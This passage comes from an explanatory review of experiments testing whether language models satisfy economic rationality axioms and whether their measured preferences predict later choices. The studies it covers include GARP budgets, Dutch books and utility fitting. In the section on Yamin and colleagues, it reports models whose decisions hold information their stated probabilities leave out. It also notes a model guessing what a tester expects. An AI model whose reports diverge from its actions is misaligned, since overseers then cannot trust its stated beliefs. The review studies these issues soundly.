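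In 1962 the economist Gary Becker pointed out that even people who choose at random respond to prices, because the same money buys less of a good when its price rises. Suppose many shoppers each split $10 at random between tea and coffee. On average they spend $5 on tea, so they buy an average of 5 kilos if tea costs $1 a kilo and 2.5 kilos if it costs $2. Their average demand falls as the price rises, as economic theory predicts, although none of them has any preferences. So when utility maximisation correctly predicts how people who violate GARP respond to prices, the prediction might have been right even if they had chosen at random.

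Aguiar and Kashaev's simulated shoppers are based on Becker's random ones. For each budget, a program splits the money at random among the three goods, and draws again if the purchase would create a cycle with earlier purchases. Without this check, the shoppers would on average spend a third of the budget on each good, and buy half as much of a good when its price doubled. Chronos-2 was originally trained on many kinds of time series, and may not have learned this relationship between price and quantity from them. The improvement could therefore come from learning about budgets, consistency, or both.

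The paper's comparisons don't separate these explanations. Aguiar and Kashaev compare the trained model with the original one and with forecasts drawn at random from each budget. The random forecasts have an error of about 30, twice that of the trained model, but much of that error comes from their randomness. A fairer test of Becker's explanation would be to forecast that everyone spends a third of the budget on each good. A more direct test would be to train Chronos-2 on 50,000 random shoppers without the GARP check and measure how much of the improvement remained.

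Less of the improvement might remain, because a random shopper's earlier purchases are no guide to the next one. Training on such shoppers would push the model towards making the same forecast for everybody. The GARP check links each simulated shopper's purchases to one another, so using a person's history helps the model predict. But other links are possible. For example, we could simulate shoppers who each have a favourite way of splitting their money but often depart from it at random. Many of them would violate GARP, yet their past purchases would still help predict the next one. If training on these shoppers worked equally well, the improvement would come from people's tastes persisting rather than from the consistency that GARP tests.

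## Experiments on whether language models satisfy the axioms

Researchers can give a language model the same tests they give people and repeat them thousands of times. The results depend on the model and on the wording of the questions, so we can infer little about a 2026 model from a 2023 model's score.

### Dividing a budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at varying exchange rates. There were four pairs of goods and 100 runs for each pair. People from a representative US sample did the same tasks.

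| Goods | Runs that satisfied GARP | Mean CCEI | People's mean CCEI | Mean CCEI with reworded prices | Mean CCEI with 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now and in a month | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for another | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

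Among simulated choosers who divided their points at random, 99.9% violated GARP. But a model could satisfy GARP perfectly just by following a fixed rule, such as putting 50 points on each good every time.

GPT-3.5 bought more of whichever good was cheaper, but it may have done so by following a simple rule. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to the choices for each pair of goods, essentially of the form w·a^r + (1 − w)·b^r, where a and b are the amounts of the two goods. For GPT-3.5, w was between 0.50 and 0.51 and r between 0.47 and 0.52 for all four pairs. If both are exactly 0.5, an agent divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates. If a point buys three units of one good or one unit of the other, the agent spends 75 points on the first good and 25 on the second. GPT-3.5 may have applied this rule to meat, money and risk alike. The estimates for people varied much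 more between pairs, with w from 0.51 to 0.74 and r from 0.33 to 0.98.

The model's consistency scores fell sharply when Chen and colleagues changed the wording of the exchange rates from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", although the budgets stayed the same. For the risky assets, the correlation between relative price and relative quantity went from −0.98 to −0.05. A utility function fitted to the original answers would have predicted the reworded ones badly. The scores also fell when the model had to choose from a list of 11 ways to divide the points. Both changes made people less consistent too, but by a smaller amount.

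*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the tasks with newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had mean scores between 0.994 and 1.000, and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had scores between 0.953 and 0.994. Offering a list of 21 options, or putting all 25 decisions in one prompt, lowered the scores of the small models only. The larger models therefore did not have GPT-3.5's difficulty with lists.

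In this study, telling a model to act as someone of a particular age, sex, education, ethnicity or occupation had no significant effect on consistency. But Wang and colleagues found that such personas did change what the models chose in games about sharing money and taking risks. Two perfectly consistent personas can choose differently, so a forecaster has to know which one the model is using. The evidence on consistency is mixed, since Andrews cites a study by Wen (2025) in which expert personas such as "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

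### When the same question gets different answers

A language model may choose A over B on one occasion and B over A on the next, so researchers need a version of transitivity for choice probabilities. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used two:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if the model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it chooses A over C at least half the time.
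- The mixture model: on each occasion the model draws a transitive ranking at random and follows it. This implies that P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) is at most 1.

Suppose a language model chooses X over Y with probability 90%, Y over Z with probability 90%, and X over Z with probability 60%. These probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but not the mixture model, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds the mixture model's limit of 1. Conversely, a language model that follows Alice's, Bob's or Carol's ranking from the boardroom example, each a third of the time, fits the mixture model but violates weak stochastic transitivity, because it chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X with probability two-thirds each.

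Song and colleagues tested ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on five sets of five gambles, using six wordings and both orders of presentation, and collected 60,000 choices. The models had to answer without reasoning first. For each combination of language model, set of gambles and wording, the researchers compared each version of transitivity with a statistical model that allows any choice probabilities. They counted a violation if the evidence favoured this unrestricted model by a factor of more than about three.

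Only 11 of the 600 comparisons showed a violation, and ten of those were violations of the mixture model. The other comparisons supported transitivity or were inconclusive. Seven of the 11 violations came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six came from a single wording, which gave the chances as percentages and the prizes with a dollar sign.

A model can pass the test while ignoring the gambles, even though only 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and 5% satisfy the mixture model. If it always answers "Gamble 1", combining the two orders gives a probability of 50% for every pair, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is below the limit of 1. All the violations came from models that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions. The base models, trained only to continue text, had none, and the mixture model consistently described them best. We would expect this if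 they mostly chose by position, so their lack of violations may not be evidence that they rank the gambles.

### Four axioms, with and without reasoning

Tak and colleagues designed a separate test for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

| Axiom | Questions | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness axiom | The same two options in both orders | No decision, or a different choice after the swap |
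| Transitivity | Every pair from a set of three options | A cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a chance p of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 | More than one switch between the options |
| Independence | Two options, then the same two mixed with a third | A reversed preference |

Reasoning before answering improved results across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that economists shouldn't estimate utility functions for models that answer without reasoning, because those models often fail even these tests.

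In the continuity and independence tests, the prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model can follow that instruction by calculating average winnings, whatever it would otherwise have preferred. However, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, also maximised average winnings in later tasks that gave no goal. Many of its choices between gambles are therefore easy to predict, but the prediction relies on knowing its utility function.

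The function also depended on the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told the model to express even mild fear, it never chose to gamble, so a forecast based on its choices under a neutral prompt would have been wrong. Yet emotional prompts reduced its compliance with the axioms only modestly, and its choices largely satisfied them under both prompts.

In one transcript, Qwen3-4B was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. It reasoned at length about what the user might be testing, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent" because it can't receive money, and then chose the $30. If a model's answers partly reflect guesses about the expected reply, they may be consistent within a questionnaire but still predict its choices elsewhere poorly.

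### Bets that a model is sure to lose

According to Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) built money pumps to exploit models' intransitive preferences and Dutch books to exploit their incoherent probabilities. They also reduced these weaknesses by correcting the models' answers afterwards. A company could do the same in a product, so the product may obey an axiom that the model inside it violates.

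*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples of Dutch books against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, set to a low level of reasoning. In separate conversations, the model gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. Someone who sold it a $1 ticket on each at those prices would collect $1.23 and pay out $1 either way. The model also gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but 10% when the question was whether the toll would "reach four figures".

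Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how exposed 15 models were to bets that guarantee a loss. They showed each model a stock's returns over 60 days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked 14 questions, covering every combination of ranges, each in a separate session. They then computed the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked.

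In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The bettor buys a ticket on each range and sells one on the combined range. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps the price difference of 0.0334, or about 1.1 cents for each dollar of tickets.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with mean squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Coherence also depended on the prompt. Naming the company made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, a news headline made it even less coherent, and irrelevant details could multiply the profit by ten. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also raised the profit.

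Training models to predict text may be one cause of their incoherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that a model can be incoherent because it predicts text perfectly. Suppose 70% of formal texts assert a claim, but only 30% of informal ones do. A perfect imitator will give the claim a probability of 70% when asked formally and 30% when asked informally. If it trades at those probabilities, someone can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 30 cents in an informal conversation, then sell it back for 70 cents in a formal one. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the imitation is already perfect.

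### Utilities for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked about a much wider range of 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They asked each of 23 models which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order. An algorithm chose which pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes that seemed close in utility.

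They then fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome x varies from one occasion to the next. It follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the language model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. This gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

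Larger and more capable models had more decisive and less cyclic preferences. For the largest, the chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that chooses by tossing a coin. This is strong evidence of an approximate ranking, but not of exact transitivity. 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three, so even if only one set in a thousand were cyclic, there would be about 20,000 cycles. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out comparisons more accurately as models grew.

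In the example of the traveller, the distances between utilities came from choices between lotteries. Here they come from how often a model chooses one outcome over another, so Mazeika and colleagues could use lotteries as a further test. They compared the fitted utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes, and found that the gap was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as with a Democratic victory in 2028, where the prizes are victories by particular candidates.

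The axioms don't imply this result, since an agent can satisfy all four while the frequency of its choices reflects something other than its attitude to risk. But a small average gap doesn't rule out reversals like Allais's, which depend on a single ticket in a hundred.

The researchers also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The fitted function therefore helped predict answers outside the forced choices, but it was often wrong.

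The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options or put the question after a long passage of code. Personas had a much larger effect. When a model answered as Bernie Sanders and then as Donald Trump, the two sets of utilities had a correlation of only 0.13. So a fitted utility function describes a model under a particular kind of prompt.

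These findings support the claim that larger models' answers to direct questions roughly fit a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that value systems have emerged in the models. The fit alone can't establish that, since a model could produce the same ranking by estimating how good each outcome would sound to most readers. Andrews also notes that later stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found substantial incoherence.

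### Consistency as a training target

Most of these studies check selected consequences of the axioms. Andrews proposes using the exact tests that representation theorems provide, both to evaluate models and to train them. Each test gives a penalty that is zero if some probabilities or some utility function can explain all the answers. For stated probabilities, the penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. For choices under budget constraints, it is 1 − CCEI. Prices are drawn at random so that a perfect score almost certainly means the choices satisfy GARP.

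Andrews adds an index for subjective expected utility that works like the CCEI. It applies Echenique and Saito's axiom, but counts one payoff as larger than another only if the first is still larger when multiplied by a fraction e. The agent that bought 2 rain tickets and 4 dry ones, and later 8 rain tickets and 6 dry ones, violated the axiom. Once e falls to 0.75, 8 tickets no longer count as more than 6, and the violation disappears. The index is therefore 0.75 and the penalty 0.25. Andrews found no study that had applied such a test to language models.

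Developers wouldn't need correct answers or human ratings to calculate these penalties, so they could generate as many problems as they liked. Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways and counting inconsistencies between the model's choices across the descriptions. That would penalise the sensitivity to wording that GPT-3.5 showed. The model should keep one role within each batch, because a cautious pensioner and a venture capitalist have no reason to make the same choices.

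Andrews accepts that coherence does not determine a model's objective, so a model could reduce every penalty to zero and still have absurd beliefs or harmful goals. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% but cannot be exploited by a Dutch book.

In Dragonevskiy's experiments, training small models against an adversary that looks for Dutch books made them about a hundred times less exploitable on statements and their negations. But half of the runs ended in uninformative answers. A model that gives every statement a probability of 50%, for instance, is safe from Dutch books on a statement and its negation. Adding a term that rewarded calibration, the match between probabilities and actual frequencies, fixed this without reducing accuracy. A model with 7 billion parameters, however, was almost perfectly coherent but also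 almost totally confident on most questions.

### Which axioms hold, and which tests could have failed

Transitivity has the best support. Larger models nearly satisfy it when they choose between described outcomes or divide budgets, and random choice would have failed both tests badly. But much of this evidence comes from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024, and in GPT-3.5, changing how the prompt stated prices removed most of the consistency.

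Whether a model satisfies the completeness axiom depends on how researchers interpret its choices between outcomes it values about equally. In such cases, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference. They average the answers from the two orders, which records the pair as 50–50, and the utilities they fit then predict held-out choices better. Tak and colleagues count a choice that changes with the order as a violation of the axiom. A better test would be to add $10 to one option. An indifferent model should then choose that option in both orders, but a model with incomplete preferences might not.

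The continuity test can't detect a violation of continuity, and no other finite test could. An agent that accepts no risk of ending up with $10 violates the axiom, but it would pass because it switches only once, taking the certain $20 at every tested chance of $30 up to 95% and the $30 at 100%.

The independence test is easy for a different reason. One of its questions offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who likes money should choose the first, whatever their attitude to risk. Allais's lotteries, without an instruction to maximise money, would be a harder test of the axiom. A model that maximises average winnings would still pass, by choosing L1 and L3, but one that favours certainty as many people do would fail.

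Of the axioms, models most clearly violate the laws of probability, especially when related questions are asked in separate conversations. These tests are powerful because they check every implication of the laws for the chosen events. The violations also make it harder to predict a model's decisions from its stated beliefs. Andrews cites Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found that the probabilities models state don't fully explain their choices.

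## Experiments on whether measured preferences predict new choices

A utility function fitted to some of a language model's answers can accurately predict its other answers to the same kind of question. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied the method of Mazeika and colleagues to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model made four kinds of choices: between saving people of different religions, between saving people of different nationalities, between saving animals of different species, and between political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and every type of outcome.

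Some of these choices were probably easy to predict. Three of the four types of outcome combined a group with a number of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas, so always guessing the larger number might predict many of those choices correctly. But that rule can't explain the whole result, because the utilities also predicted 92.1% of the choices between policies, the fourth type.

These forecasts concern new pairings of outcomes that the model had already compared with others. Forecasts become less reliable as the new choices differ more from the original questions, and the fitted utilities haven't helped at all in predicting some kinds of behaviour.

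### Better and worse versions of an outcome

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, so a series about a generator could run from a very poor one to an excellent one. They kept only the series that GPT-5.5 could put back in the intended order.

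Each model then compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed statements on other subjects. It made each comparison 20 times, with each option listed first in half of the trials. Each pairing of a series with a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if it never falls as the outcome improves.

The standard GPT-5.4 model, answering without reasoning, passed on only 41.3% of its curves, compared with an average of 59.5% for all 16 models and settings. When choosing directly between two versions of the same outcome, it chose the better one 99% of the time, but this preference often didn't carry over to comparisons with something else.

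If seven different win rates came in a random order, only one curve in 5,040 would pass, so even a low pass rate is far better than chance by that standard. But the test is also strict, because a single small dip fails a curve. If a model's true chance of choosing the outcome rose from 50% to 60% between two versions, and its 20 answers about each version were independent, the measured rate would still fall about one time in five. Random variation like this probably explains only some of the failures, because Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which makes answers nearly repeatable, and the models usually gave the same answer in almost every trial.

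Some failures are also compatible with weak stochastic transitivity, the version of transitivity that Song and colleagues tested. Suppose a model always chooses the fourth version of an outcome over a fixed statement, but chooses the fifth version only when it comes first. The win rate drops from 100% to 50%, so the curve fails. The model still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that it choose the fifth version at least half the time.

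The test allows ties, so it is easier to pass than the figure of one in 5,040 suggests. For example, if the fixed statement is so attractive that the model always chooses it, the curve stays at zero and passes. Suppose a model ignores how good the varied outcome is. For each version, it gives the same answer in all 20 trials, and there is a 5% chance that this answer is the varied outcome. 74% of this model's curves would pass.

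Flat curves may explain some of the high scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1% with reasoning, but only 58.0% of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest share of any model. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had a pass rate of 25.3%, but 86.1% of its curves had such a trend. The pass rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model responds to improvements.

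These results also complicate Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent. The mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the standard model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed about as often as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more coherent. They also report that models did best on outcomes about life and species, and worst on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree more. But these categories contain only four, one and three series of outcomes respectively, so the pattern could easily come from the wording of a few statements.

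### Predicting the missing comparisons

For a forecaster, the second part of the study matters more. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 80% of the pairings in each series and used it to predict the other 20%. If t is the version's place in the series, from 1 to 7, and c is the fixed statement, then the log odds that the model chooses the varied outcome are

α + β(t − 4) + γ_c.

Here β measures how much each improvement matters, and γ_c allows some fixed statements to be harder to beat than others. If β is 0.69, each improvement doubles the odds, so if the fourth version has a 50% chance of beating a fixed statement, the fifth has a 67% chance of beating the same statement and the sixth has an 80% chance.

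Each forecast score is the probability that the formula gave the varied outcome a higher chance of being chosen in a trial where the model chose it than in a trial where it didn't. Guessing would score 50%. The forecasts averaged 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the version numbers before fitting the formula. The formula fitted to shuffled numbers still does better than guessing because it can capture which fixed statements the model tends to choose over the varied outcome.

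These forecasts can be good even when many curves fail. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning scored 85.4%, although three quarters of its curves fell at some point. A few reversals still allow a rough forecast of how a model will choose.

But the test is fairly easy. The data used to fit the formula usually included choices between the same fixed statement and five or six of the seven versions, and between the same version and about 24 of the 30 statements. Predicting the remaining choices meant filling gaps in a table, much as transitivity fills gaps in a ranking. A harder test would fit the formula to choices about the worse versions of an outcome and predict choices about the better ones, or predict choices about a series left out of the fitting data.

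### What reasoning changes

Six of the models answered both with and without reasoning. In each cell of this table, the first figure is without reasoning and the second is with it.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant upward trend | Score on held-out choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% | 85.4% → 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% | 93.3% → 95.4% |
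| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% | 94.2% → 96.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% | 89.1% → 95.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% | 94.2% → 95.2% |

With reasoning, five of the six models passed the test on more curves, which agrees with what Tak and colleagues found for the four axioms. GLM-4.5 passed on fewer. The share of curves with a clear upward trend fell for all six. More passes and fewer upward trends would both occur if reasoning made models settle firmly on one side of a comparison, which would make more of their curves flat. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from models being more decisive.

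With reasoning, held-out choices became easier to predict for all six models, including GLM-4.5. Nemotron's score rose by six percentage points, but its score with shuffled version numbers rose by thirteen. Most of the gain therefore came from predicting which fixed statements Nemotron tended to choose, and the version numbers added less than before. This still helps a forecaster, but it isn't evidence that reasoning made Nemotron respond more consistently to improvements.

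### Changing the user

A forecaster may also need to predict the same kind of choice in a different context. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models make 240 choices between hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The rooms differed in price, floor, view and four other features. The researchers then worked out how much each model would pay for each feature. For example, if a harbour view raises the log odds of choosing a room by 0.6 and every extra HK$100 lowers them by 0.2, the view is worth HK$300 to the model.

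The room choices of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro implied sensible prices for hotel room features, generally higher than those from a study of hotel guests. The prices rose when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, or listed expensive rooms the user had chosen before. They fell when the prompt described a student or listed cheap rooms the user had chosen. Four smaller models gave no usable prices. The recurring problems were that they chose the first room whatever its features, or seemed to prefer paying more.

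An assistant should spend less on behalf of a student, so these shifts aren't a fault. But a forecaster has to know who the user is, or at least what the prompt says about them, to predict the next booking.

### From stated probabilities to decisions

Another approach is to predict a model's choices from the beliefs it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this with four medical tasks, involving heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In one session, a model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same information and decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or make no diagnosis. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

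The first test checks whether the stated probability includes all the information the model has about the patient's condition. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% probability of having the condition, then diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 18 of those 40 have it, but only 12 of the other 60 do, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities left out.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but most of the failures were small. When Yamin and colleagues predicted who was ill from the stated probability, adding the model's decision reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5–6% for the other three models.

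A model can fail this test without hiding a belief. Rounding could cause some failures, since a model that reports 30% for both a 28% and a 33% chance may still treat the two patients differently. A model could also give more weight to a missed diagnosis in older patients. The test rules this out by assuming that the value of a decision depends only on whether the patient is ill. Without some such assumption, a utility function could explain any set of decisions, just as one explains the twitching robot.

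The second test is whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. The results for six more were compatible with a consistent shift but didn't establish one. The remaining combination, Llama 4 Scout on the fever task, violated the condition.

Yamin and colleagues' test allows any utility function that depends only on the decision and the patient's condition. A model that diagnosed fewer patients as its stated probability of illness rose would therefore also pass, because some utility function, however strange, would make that behaviour rational. To predict that a model will diagnose the condition more often as that probability rises, a forecaster must also assume that the model prefers correct diagnoses to incorrect ones.

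Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities each AI model stated were consistent with each other. For example, the stated chance of heart disease should equal the average of the chances with and without some further finding, weighted by how likely that finding is. The AI models typically broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical model did. Those that did well on the tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well on this one, so we can't tell whether a model acts on its stated probabilities by checking whether they obey the laws of probability.

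### From questionnaires to games

Economists measure people's concern for others with short tasks, such as splitting a sum of money with a stranger. They trust these tasks partly because the results predict what people do when real money is at stake. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) asked whether such results also predict what language models do. They gave 15 of these tasks to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, and had the same models play three games against a scripted partner whose rule the models knew.

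In each round of each game, both players receive ten tokens:

- In the public goods game, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but also pays the partner, so that contributing costs the giver and, with equal rates of return, benefits the pair.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they keep if their joint contribution is too small.
- In the common-pool game, the players draw on a shared resource that can collapse if they take too much.

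Each game also has environmental effects, which the players see but which don't change their earnings. Abels and colleagues describe a model's preferences in the tasks and the games with one utility function:

U = [m((1 − a)X + aY) − q|X − Y| + nE]/10.

X is what the model earns, Y is what its partner earns and E is the effect on the environment. The numbers m, q and n are the weights the model gives to money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. A negative q means the model prefers unequal earnings. The number a is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's earnings.

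Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave the partner's money about as much weight as their own in the short tasks (a was about one half), but almost no weight in any of the games (a was close to zero). They also gave the environment a high weight in the tasks and a lower one in the games.

These differences can reverse a forecast. Suppose that in the last round of the public goods game a contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and that the environment and equality don't matter. Contributing one token changes the utility of the outcome in proportion to

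−0.4(1 − a) + 0.8a = 1.2a − 0.4.

This is positive if a is above 1/3. We would predict that the model contributes all ten tokens if a is 1/2 and none if a is 0.

Abels and colleagues tested such forecasts in the last round of each game. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than their answers to the short tasks predicted. Muse and Qwen differed most from the forecast in the public goods game, where they kept much more and left their partners with much less. Failures to plan ahead can't explain the difference, because there were no later rounds to plan for.

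The tasks and games may not have offered quite the same outcomes, however. In the tasks, the other person was usually a passive recipient, while in the games it was a player making its own decisions. In the tasks, money for the environment went to a non-profit organisation or paid to retire emission permits, but in the games the prompt only reported changes in environmental units. A model could consistently value a donation more than an abstract unit. To predict its choices in the games, forecasters would then need to know how much more, and they couldn't learn that from the tasks alone.

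### From one game to another

Choices in one game were a better guide to choices in another. To measure this, Abels and colleagues instructed the models to adopt each of 24 personas, such as one that cared only about its own money and another only about the environment. They then fitted the utility function to each model's choices under each persona.

They also allowed for five ways a model might depart from perfect play: it might give less weight to later rounds, consider only the current round, choose the best action unreliably, tend to repeat its last action, or occasionally choose at random. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

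Within each game, they fitted this model to three quarters of the scenarios and used it to predict choices in the rest. In every game and on all six measures of accuracy, it predicted better than a version that took the preferences from the instructions and fitted only the errors. It also did better than a version that fitted the preferences but assumed the agent made almost no mistakes. An agent's observed choices are therefore a better guide to its new choices than the preferences stated in its prompt.

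The harder test used a model fitted in one game, without adjustment, to predict choices in another. The baseline was a hypothetical player that had exactly the instructed preferences and played almost perfectly. The transferred model identified the chosen action more often than this baseline in most cases, including every forecast of the collective-risk game. It did slightly worse when predicting Qwen's choices in the common-pool game and when predicting Muse's public goods choices from its common-pool choices. In every case, it better predicted how choices were spread across the eleven possible actions.

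The imaginary player is a weak baseline for probability forecasts, because it puts nearly all the probability on one action and scores very badly whenever the model chooses another. Comparing predictions of which action the model chooses is fairer. A stronger baseline might predict that a model will give up the same share of its tokens in the second game as in the first.

Play in the collective-risk game gave the best forecasts of play in the other two games, for all three models and on all six measures. Play in the common-pool game was less useful, perhaps because different goals can lead to similar actions there. In one version of that game, a player who takes x units from the resource while the partner takes 4 earns 10 + 0.2x(8 − x) tokens. Taking 4 units earns 13.2 tokens, while taking 10 earns 6. A selfish player would therefore take 4, and could look as though it wanted to protect the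 resource. When the models were told to care only about the environment, the fitted environmental weight averaged 0.42 in this game, compared with 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game.

The transfer results cover only models with instructed preferences. Both games used the same persona, so some of the consistency between them must come from the shared prompt. Abels and colleagues don't report how well a fit to choices in one game predicts choices in another without such instructions. That case matters most for finding out whether a model has stable preferences of its own. The two games also share their players, tokens and types of outcome. An agent running a company's servers faces decisions that differ from these games much more than the games differ from each other.

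When the models had personas, the weights fitted to the short tasks had a correlation of 0.83 with the instructed weights, only a little below the 0.87 to 0.92 for the games. But for personas that cared only about money, the average weight on money was 0.63 in the tasks and 0.98 in the games. So the tasks can detect which preferences a prompt asks for but misjudge how strongly those preferences will influence play.

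### From preferences to effort

After fitting the utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models work harder for a reward they want, as people usually do. They asked each model to write an essay, a summary of a grant proposal or a report on a technical incident, or to translate a text from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt, and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which were not told which outcome the writer had been offered, then judged which text was better.

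| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

These figures exclude ties. The first comes from 8,400 pairs of texts (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%) and isn't distinguishable from chance for any combination of model and task. Outcomes further apart in the ranking made no more difference than closer ones, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. The models also wrote no better when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than when offered nothing.

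The other comparisons rule out some simple explanations. The judges could tell better texts from worse ones, and the models weren't already writing as well as they could, because an appeal to do well improved their work. The models also took some account of the stated outcomes, since they wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. But that effect may come from training to avoid helping with harmful requests rather than from weighing one outcome against another.

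Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences in the questionnaire don't act as incentives. That describes the results fairly, but the results don't show that the models violate an axiom. Suppose that trying harder raises the chance of winning from 50% to 77%, that winning adds u to a model's utility and that the extra effort subtracts c. An expected utility maximiser makes the effort only if 0.27u is greater than c. If c is greater than 0.27u for every outcome in the test, the model won't try harder for any of them. The questionnaire measured the utilities of the outcomes but included no question about effort, so a forecaster couldn't have learned c from it.

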